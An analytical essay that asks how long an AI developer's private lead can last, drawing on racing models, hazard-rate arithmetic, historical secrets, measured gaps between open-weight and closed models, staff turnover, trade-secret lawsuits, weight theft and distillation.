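A follower also has to know that it needs to hurry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that might hold back for fear of a disaster that would ruin them both. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can race ahead until then without its rival responding. If both firms have agreed to go at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed for six months, it gets ahead by three months of full-speed progress.

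In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm gains this lead only through surprise, because hidden capabilities bring in no profit and do not speed up its research. A firm that also used its hidden AI model for research could get further ahead. But surprise helps only against a rival that has been holding back, because a rival already going as fast as it can could not speed up in response.

### How much six months is worth

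A six-month lead can come to matter much more even if it stays six months long. In Gan's main example, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A follower exactly six months behind on the same path would at first trail by about 6 per cent of the total distance, and by more than half of it when the leader finished.

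Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed an even faster acceleration, like the one in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead would then mean a roughly millionfold difference in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). He compared this to a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Kokotajlo reckoned that if everything went a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead in military technology.

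Nobody knows whether AI progress will get that fast. According to the website for AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the same group, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead would contain about a year of progress at the old rate, which is a substantial advantage but far less than 50 years.

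It is also unclear how closely power follows the number of ideas. When a reader asked Kokotajlo whether a decisive advantage should depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that a project needs a shorter lead in time as progress speeds up, and he hoped someone could find historical data to test it.

A head start may also matter little if the follower has many more chips. Kokotajlo argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world. In one version of his example, Israel was six months ahead with 5 per cent of the world's computing power, and the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped that version almost at once because he thought the United States would catch up quickly.

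The leader also has to turn better research into some other advantage before the follower catches up, and other people may control what it needs. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If the leader offered ASML too small a share of the profits, ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower. Kokotajlo thought the leader could avoid this by buying ASML, or by paying its suppliers to switch sides and then building the machines itself. He guessed this would take less than six months, but even five months would use up most of the lead.

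## What historical base rates for private leads measure

Darwin kept natural selection largely to himself for sixteen years, and GCHQ was about six and a half years ahead with public-key cryptography. AI developers seem to lose their leads much faster. By most estimates from 2026, the best freely downloadable models are three to ten months behind the best models that companies run only on their own servers.

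The figures for unpublished theories and for AI leads measure different things. The leads ended for different reasons, and the people who timed them counted from and to different events. So although the famous theories stayed private far longer than any measured AI lead, that doesn't by itself contradict half of step 5, the claim that base rates from unpublished theories understate how long private leads in AI last.

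### Three ways for a lead to end

A private lead ends when a rival makes the same discovery, when the discovery leaks, or when its holder discloses it. A historical average of how long leads lasted combines all three cases. Private use gives the holder a reason to delay disclosure, but it doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery. How much private use lengthens leads therefore depends on how many used to end in disclosure.

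The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a surviving lead ends. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 1.0 a year for rediscovery and 0.5 a year each for leaks and disclosure. If the rates are constant and independent, they add up to 2.0 a year, and the average lead lasts 1 / 2.0 years, or six months. Rediscovery ends half of all leads, and leaks and disclosure each end a quarter.

Suppose the holder never discloses. The total falls to 1.5 a year, and the average lead grows to 1 / 1.5 years, or eight months. But the rivals also have AI. If it helps them rediscover things one and a half times as fast, the total returns to 2.0 a year and the average lead returns to six months.

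| Situation | Rediscovery | Leaks | Disclosure | Average lead | Chance of lasting over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder sometimes discloses | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months | 14% |
| Holder never discloses | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 months | 22% |
| Never discloses, rivals 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 months | 14% |
| Never discloses, rivals twice as fast | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.8 months | 8% |

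The holder may still be better off in the third row than in the first if its model lets it do more research in the same six months.

How much a holder gains by staying silent depends on the share of leads that end in disclosure. If none do, the holder gains nothing. If leads end at a rate of 2.0 per year and disclosure accounts for 1.5 of that, a holder who stopped disclosing would lengthen the average lead from six months to two years, and rivals would have to rediscover things much faster to cancel that out.

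### Why the rates are neither constant nor independent

A constant rate of rediscovery describes AI poorly, because it implies that a lead that has lasted two years is as likely to end next month as one that began yesterday. A rival that needs a new training run can't match the leader in the first week, so the chance of rediscovery starts near zero and rises as the rival's run nears completion. Chance matters little when two developers are on the same path, like Kokotajlo's two cars, because the follower reaches the same point after a fixed delay.

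Secrets also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose that half of them have a total rate of 4 a year and the other half a rate of 0.5. The easy half last three months on average and the hard half two years, so the overall average of about thirteen and a half months describes neither half well. Nearly all the secrets that survive their first year belong to the hard half. Someone who learns that a secret has already lasted a year should therefore expect it to last about two more years.

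Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because a holder's silence can change the rates of rediscovery and theft. Rivals learn from what a company releases, so if it releases less, they may take longer to rediscover the rest. People may also be more tempted to steal a model that nobody can rent.

A study of biologists provides some evidence that the rates are linked. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied races to work out the structures of proteins. Research teams deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive, and Hill and Stein used it to identify teams that had raced to solve the same structure and see which won. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine, scientists in the most competitive races deposited their findings two months sooner than scientists working on less sought-after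 proteins, and the quality of their work suffered.

If scientists disclose early because they expect a rival to make the same discovery, then some leads that ended in disclosure would otherwise have ended in rediscovery a few weeks later. Silence would have extended those leads by much less than the sum above predicts. Historical records can't show this because they contain only whichever came first, disclosure or rediscovery.

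The scientists also overestimated the penalty for losing a race. They expected a project that lost, or "got scooped", to receive 59 per cent fewer citations, but Hill and Stein found that the true figure was 21 per cent. In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Hill and Stein reported that scooped teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all. The data begin when a team deposits a structure, so they leave out anyone who gave up earlier, and the real penalty may be somewhat higher. Still, scientists in this field seem to hurry to disclose partly because they overestimate the penalty. Using a base rate from structural biology to forecast what companies will do would build in the effect of that mistake, even though companies disclose for different reasons.

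### How the secrets in the historical cases came out

The cases of Darwin, GCHQ, Thorp, IBM, Leeuwenhoek and the Chamberlens can be sorted by how each lead ended.

| Secret | Length of lead | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 16 years | Wallace's rediscovery |
| Public-key cryptography | about 6½ years | Diffie and Hellman's rediscovery |
| Thorp's option formula | about 6 years | Black and Scholes's rediscovery, with help from Thorp's own book |
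| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM | about 16 years | Biham and Shamir's rediscovery |
| Seeing microbes | about 14 months from the detailed letter | Hooke's replication, with Leeuwenhoek's letter to guide him |
| Obstetric forceps | over 100 years | A leak or a sale; historians disagree |

Rediscovery ended most of these leads, and no holder simply decided to publish everything. If these six cases were typical, the rate of voluntary disclosure would be close to zero, and an AI developer that refused to disclose would gain almost no advantage over the people in the table.

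The famous secrets are not typical, because historians mostly remember secrets that lasted, such as the forceps. A chemist who finds something in March and publishes it in September also has a private lead, but historians don't write about it. Most private leads in ordinary science are like the chemist's, and they usually end in disclosure. So step 1, which says that private leads in science usually ended soon, is probably true of everyday research, but it is wrong about most of the famous secrets, including the one people cite most often.

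These records also omit secrets that never came out, such as a method that a firm used for thirty years and then forgot, or an AI model that a company trained, used and deleted without telling anyone. A statistician can record the duration so far of a secret that is still being kept as a minimum, but only if she knows the secret exists. The missing secrets probably include many of the longest-lived ones, which would make the true average longer than the recorded one. But leads of only three weeks also go unrecorded, so it is hard to say how large the error is.

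### How quickly firms learn about one another's work

Edwin Mansfield (1985), an American economist, collected data from 100 American firms on how fast technological information reaches rivals, which nobody had studied systematically. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

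This is the best support for the view that industrial secrets don't last, but it measures when rivals had the information, not when they could use it. A rival that knows how a process works still has to build the plant. The average also includes products on sale, which rivals could take apart, so a firm that used its invention only in-house might have kept it secret for longer than Mansfield's one-year average, though the averages don't show how much longer.

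In 2006, the economists Adams, Clemmons and Stephan used citations to trace how ideas spread between American companies. They found that diffusion between firms peaked after 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Because firms can cite only what they can read, these lags measure diffusion after knowledge becomes public, when any private lead is already over. They are three or four times as long as Mansfield's figure for private leads, but the two aren't comparable. The study does suggest that firms can take years to use an idea that is available to everyone, so a follower doesn't catch up with the leader immediately after disclosure.

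### How far followers trail in AI

For AI, the best measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers often use the same models to estimate how far China trails the United States. The gap between open and closed models isn't identical to the gap between the two countries, since American companies publish weights too.

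Epoch AI (2026) estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous, because the open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of comparisons that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the average would be six months.

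The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same spring and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school examinations, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek's model.

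Eight months is twice Epoch's average, partly because of the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI also used private tests, which developers can't easily tune their models for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on an internet forum, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

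The two estimates also count from different dates. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, and counted the eight months from GPT-5's release. Epoch counts from the last day on which the level being matched was the best available. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150.0, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out more than eight months later, in April 2026, with 151.6. But if GPT-5 was still the best model until Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November with 153.5, Epoch's method gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of about five months, even on the stricter test.

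Epoch's figure is a reasonable measure of how out of date a user of open models is. But a private lead starts when the leader first has an ability, so CAISI's way of counting suits the argument about secret leads better.

Later estimates vary by subject as well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cyber security it matched a model from February. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the leading open models four to seven months behind in that field, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's own cyber index to place GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind the closed models.

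The newest figures, from 3 December, are in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counts the days until open-weight models reached scores that closed models already had. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
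| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Release dates of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

These lags show no clear growth during 2026, when companies came to rely more on AI in their own research. They should have grown if private use were making calendar leads longer. Epoch's average rose from three months, for 2023 to October 2025, to four, but the British cyber estimate fell, and Raschka's latest figure for the leading Chinese model is among the shortest. The methods differ too much to read a trend from one row of the table to the next. Steady lags would fit the case in which leader and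 follower speed up at the same points on the same path.

The developers of open-weight models are also not the leaders' closest rivals. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind. The public lag among those three companies was close to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI are both several months ahead of Moonshot, but that gap doesn't help a forecaster judge whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

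### The gap between a leader's private and public models

Nearly all of these estimates compare released models. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek covers each country's "most capable publicly released" models, and Epoch acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their best ones, so its estimate may be too low. If a company is using a better model in-house, the comparison misses that part of its lead.

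When the dates are known, the correction is to add the leader's period of private use to the lag between releases and subtract the follower's. Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader released an equally good one. If the leader had used its model for three months before release and the follower had used its own for one, the follower had a model that good 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months after the leader. People who add only the leader's private period will overestimate the gap. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, which is as long as many of the lags in the table, so the correction can be large.

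CAISI's July tests included Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview, so they give a rare look at what public comparisons leave out. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5, the best released model in the comparison, scored 41 per cent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. A comparison of released models alone would have missed almost half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. How much such a comparison misses depends heavily on the skill, though. Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on a test of rewriting programs in another language, and five points behind it on a set of hacking puzzles.

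Rivals then quickly closed the gap in building attacks. In July, the two governments' institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported that it achieved the most serious kind of attack on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on about 20 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and notes that only five months earlier Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous to release.

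The committees were arguing for tougher policy towards Chinese AI, and the comparison covers a single skill. Barry's estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber security as a whole is less alarming. Even so, the committees' comparison is the closest thing to a timed private lead in AI. Anthropic's staff probably first used Mythos Preview in the first three months of 2026, and counting from then would make the lead in this skill up to about eight months. That is no longer than the usual lag behind released models. Keeping the model off the market did not obviously lengthen Anthropic's lead, though rivals could still learn from GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at many things.

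### Choosing a reference class

The lags between AI developers are a better starting point than Darwin's lead over Wallace for estimating how long a company will stay ahead with a model, because followers in AI need chips, data and training runs just as the leader does. For the leading open-weight developers, a sensible initial estimate is four to eight months between releases, adjusted for how long each side used its model in private. Among the top American companies, the lag between releases is so small that any lead comes mostly from the periods of private use, and outsiders seldom know the dates of those periods.

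Mansfield's firms are a better guide to algorithmic secrets, the undisclosed methods behind the models. They suggest that rivals will have the details in about a year, or perhaps later if the company never sells anything that reveals the method. The GCHQ and IBM cases address a narrower question, whether others will find a method without any hint from its holder. Others did in both cases, but the delays differed so much that a forecaster can conclude only that the holder's silence doesn't prevent rediscovery. The protein races are a better guide to a model's outputs, such as a proof or a drug candidate that the company wants credit for, than to the model itself.

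None of these classes supports the claim that AI leads will last longer than the historical ones. Step 5 may still be right about how much leads matter, but durations are poor evidence for that, because Thorp and GCHQ held leads of about the same length and got very different amounts out of them.

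## How staff movement, theft and imitation still close a lead

A rival doesn't need to rediscover a secret if it can hire someone who knows it, steal it, or work it out from what the leader sells. Mansfield's survey found that rivals usually had the details of a new product or process within about a year, but his averages combine all the routes by which information spreads. The route makes a big difference in AI because an employee can carry a training method to a new employer in her head, but nobody can memorise the many billions of numbers that make up a large model's weights.

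| Channel | Theory | Algorithmic secrets | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee joins a rival | Works, because one person can explain it | Works, but the rival still has to train a model | Fails, unless the employee also copies the files |
| A rival or a state steals the secret | Works, but the thief has to develop it | Works, but the thief has to train a model | Works at once, if the thief has enough chips |
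| A rival studies the output | Sometimes works | Seldom reveals much | Can't recover the file, but can copy some of the model's abilities |

Compared with a theory, weights are safer from people who change jobs and more useful to a thief.

### People who change employers

Engineers often pass on know-how without changing jobs. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven American steel companies that ran minimills, which melt down scrap. At ten of them, staff routinely swapped proprietary know-how with people at other firms, including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the answer seemed useful but not crucial, and would expect a favour in return. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free.

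The engineers withheld whatever they thought was vital to their own firm, though they sometimes misjudged what that was. For several years, a minor rolling technique let one firm make a shape that no other minimill could, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. Then its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

If AI researchers behave similarly, the small tricks that make a large training run work will spread sooner than a central idea. These tricks still matter. Von Hippel noted that many minor refinements could together have a large effect on a mill's costs. But a leader can stop this kind of trading without losing much. The eleventh firm, Quanex, refused to trade because it thought it had nothing to learn from the others. Some of the others disagreed, but a company well ahead in AI could reasonably take the same view.

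Stopping people from leaving is harder. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that employees' freedom to join rivals helped explain why Silicon Valley had outgrown Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce them since the nineteenth century, so an engineer there could leave a company and immediately join its competitor. California did protect trade secrets, but Gilson thought lawsuits were too costly and uncertain to stop most of the knowledge from moving.

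Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, so they can't rely on non-competes to keep the staff who work there. Some of their rivals can, and Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-competes and very high pay to keep their best researchers.

The venture capital firm SignalFire counted how many of the people who joined AI companies between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic had kept 80 per cent, Google DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent.

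Many staff who leave go straight to a competitor. According to figures from the data firm Zeki, published by Fortune (2026), 25 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

Together, the two sets of figures allow a rough estimate of how long a method can stay inside one company. If DeepMind loses 22 per cent of its staff in two years, it loses about 12 per cent a year. If 60 per cent of those who leave join one of those three rivals, each person who knows a method has about a 7 per cent chance per year of taking it to one of them. On average, the first person leaves for a rival after nearly three years if five people know the method, about eight months if 20 do, and less than two months if 100 do.

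This estimate is crude because the two sources cover different groups of employees in different years, and colleagues often leave together. It also counts departures rather than leaks, and someone who changes jobs may honour a confidentiality agreement or know only part of the method. Still, eight months is close enough to the year Mansfield found to suggest that ordinary job changes could spread secrets about that quickly without any spying.

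Some of the people who move know a great deal. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the start-up she had co-founded, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

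Staff movement can also preserve or lengthen a lead, because a leader that many people want to join can hire from its rivals. Zeki counted 22 people joining Anthropic in these roles in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta. By the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring only about two for each one who left. SignalFire had earlier found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. If people take secrets with them, Anthropic has probably learned more about its rivals' methods than they have about its own.

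### Trade-secret suits

Developers that can't stop employees from leaving can sue over the trade secrets those employees take. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say such suits are popular because of the fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI.

Companies that sue have had discouraging results. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing former xAI employees of taking confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time.

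xAI amended its complaint and lost again in June. One of its engineers, Xuechen Li, had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), Lin found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed its secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI had induced him to take any. She did not let xAI try a third time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) gives part of her reasoning, which was that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft.

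Even if the case had gone ahead, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI had used its secrets. The law firm Beck Reed Riden expects this to be one of the hardest questions in such suits, according to its commentary on the case, *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. An outsider can seldom tell from a finished model how its developer trained it.

Apple and OpenAI are suing each other. In July 2026, Apple accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. In November, OpenAI accused Apple of learning about its planned devices by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). OpenAI also said that 400 Apple employees had moved to OpenAI. The dispute is about hardware, not models, but someone who spends six months at an AI developer could also learn about its training methods.

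These suits may deter people from copying files before they leave. They probably do much less to stop them from using what they remember.

### What it costs to use a secret

People usually have to share a secret method with employees, contractors or partners to use it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Want More Innovation?* calls this the "knowledge leakage trap", in which the more valuable a method is, the riskier it may be to use. One chief executive complained to the researchers that "our trade secrets are constantly getting passed around".

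The article summarises a study in which Colleen Cunningham and a colleague examined more than 47,000 American oil and gas wells from 2014 to 2018. Companies get oil or gas out of these wells by pumping in fluid to fracture the rock. Some states make them list the chemicals in the fluid but let them withhold the names of any that are trade secrets. The researchers could therefore see which wells used secret ingredients without knowing what the ingredients were.

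In 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act strengthened the protection of secrets nationwide. It made the most difference in Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, where protection had been weaker. The share of wells in these three states that used at least one secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points relative to states that already protected secrets well. Companies also bought more secret ingredients from other firms. They had apparently avoided using some useful recipes because they were afraid of losing them.

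Another possible explanation is that companies only began to claim secrecy for ingredients they already used. In that case, one might expect them to have disclosed fewer new ingredients or patented less, but they did neither. The wells with secret ingredients also produced 26 per cent more oil and 6 per cent more gas on average. This doesn't prove that the ingredients caused the difference, because companies may have saved them for their most promising wells.

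Step 3 of the argument, that a developer gains by using its model in research, would be weaker if AI companies held back like this, but they have less reason to. A contractor who mixes a fracturing fluid has to handle the ingredients, whereas an employee who uses an in-house model only sends it requests and reads the answers. Thousands of people can use the model without having access to the weights or learning how the company trained it.

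Staff who use an unreleased model learn that it exists and roughly what it can do. If 2,000 people use it and they leave for rivals at 7 per cent a year, the rate estimated for DeepMind, one of them joins a rival every two or three days. A company can keep a widely used model to itself for months, but it can't expect to hide that the model exists.

When a company uses an unreleased model to improve the next one, its training methods are more exposed than the model's weights. The researchers doing this work have to know something about how the company trains models, and the model can't help much unless it can read the relevant code and results. The company could divide the work so that each team sees only a part, but this would limit what both its researchers and its model could do.

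Such rules also take time to follow. *Knowledge protection in firms*, a 2018 paper based partly on interviews at HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm, found a possible conflict between secrecy and staying ahead. Staff complained more often about delays from restrictions on communication than about worse decisions or less creative work, the effects the researchers had expected. In one case, rules on encrypting messages caused difficulties for partners in different places, who could not easily sort things out with an informal chat.

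The interviews don't show how long the delays were. HP's staff were also more worried about protecting clients' information than about rivals stealing technology, so an AI developer that expects espionage would probably need stricter rules.

Google took the opposite approach, which carried a different risk. Two of its former executives wrote that it shared almost everything with its staff, including information on nearly every upcoming product. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving-car company that grew out of Google, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking more than 14,000 documents shortly before he left to start his own company, which Uber bought six months later for an estimated $680 million.

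Even a modest slowdown could noticeably shrink an AI developer's lead. Suppose an in-house model doubles a company's pace of research, but the rules that protect the model slow all work by a tenth. The company works at 1.8 times its old pace instead of twice, so in six months it loses a little over a month's worth of research at the old pace. The rules are worth having only if they prevent leaks that would help rivals by more than that.

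### Stealing a design and stealing a model

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much of a lead can survive a successful theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Americans first tested that design on 16 July. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

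The Soviet Union had the design before anyone knew for certain that it worked, but it had no plutonium. It had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. Its first production reactor did not start up until June 1948. It lacked what Teece, writing about commercial inventions, called complementary assets.

Spying saved the Soviet Union some time in building an atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American bomb. If so, spying cut the American lead from about six or seven years to four.

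Someone who steals an algorithmic secret still has to train a model, much as the Soviet Union in 1945 still had to build a bomb after stealing the design. A rival developer already has data centres and might need only months, but an organisation without them could take much longer.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without having to train one. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download, and by mid-March hobbyists were running a version on their laptops. The largest models of 2026 need far more computing power than a laptop has, so a thief would need much better hardware to make full use of one.

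American limits on chip sales to China also limit what a Chinese organisation could do with a stolen model. It might be able to run some copies, but not enough to match the research effort of the company that trained it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out that a thief could partly get round this by using the stolen model to train smaller ones that are cheaper to run, as DeepSeek has done with its own R1 model.

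A stolen model also goes out of date. In the earlier example, two firms are six months apart and the leader builds a model that doubles its pace. If the follower steals the model on the day the leader finishes it, and has the chips to use it equally well, both firms double their pace at the same time. The calendar lead falls from six months to three, just as it would if the leader had released the model. The follower still has to work through the leader's other discoveries unless it steals those as well, and it must steal again to get the leader's next model.

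Outsiders can't check how well companies protect their unreleased models. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief from around early 2025 reported that some experts thought no company could defend an internet-connected system against a hostile state with the commercial security products then available. AI Frontiers warned that a security failure could carry over into later generations of AI, because internal models help to build their successors. Both assessments are old for this field, and companies have had time and good reason to improve since, but the breaches at OpenAI in 2023 and xAI in 2025 didn't require a hostile state.

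The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows how much an insider can steal without much skill. He joined Google in 2019 and began stealing confidential files about three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages, including information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, nearly two years after the thefts began.

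A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. The judge upheld the theft convictions.

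Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He could have sentenced Ding to up to ten years on each remaining count. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge gave him one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

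If a disorganised thief could take this much from Google, a well-trained one could presumably take more. But Ding took information about how to build and run training systems, which a rival would have to turn into working equipment. Nobody has shown publicly how much time the information saved anyone.

### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, then trains its own model on the best answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen.

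Distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it. But the student model can't do everything the teacher can, and it still needs advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get round the American developers' regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically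 to another route when someone blocked the first.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. That doesn't follow, because a company could collect a huge number of answers and still make most of its progress through its own research.

Some of the dates also don't fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 and trained its R1 and V3 models on their outputs. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after the original R1 came out. Perhaps the agencies were including later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the distillation dates they give would still be too early to include GPT-5.

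People who agree that distillation happened disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people who knew how Chinese developers worked called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

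Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation. If he is right, Chinese developers should fall further behind when American companies restrict access to their models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers some evidence that distillation, or training on another model's answers, does not transfer all of that model's abilities. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Yet in the British and American institutes' July tests, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest models often managed. Moonshot may not have asked Fable 5 for answers about such attacks, or may have asked and not received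 them.

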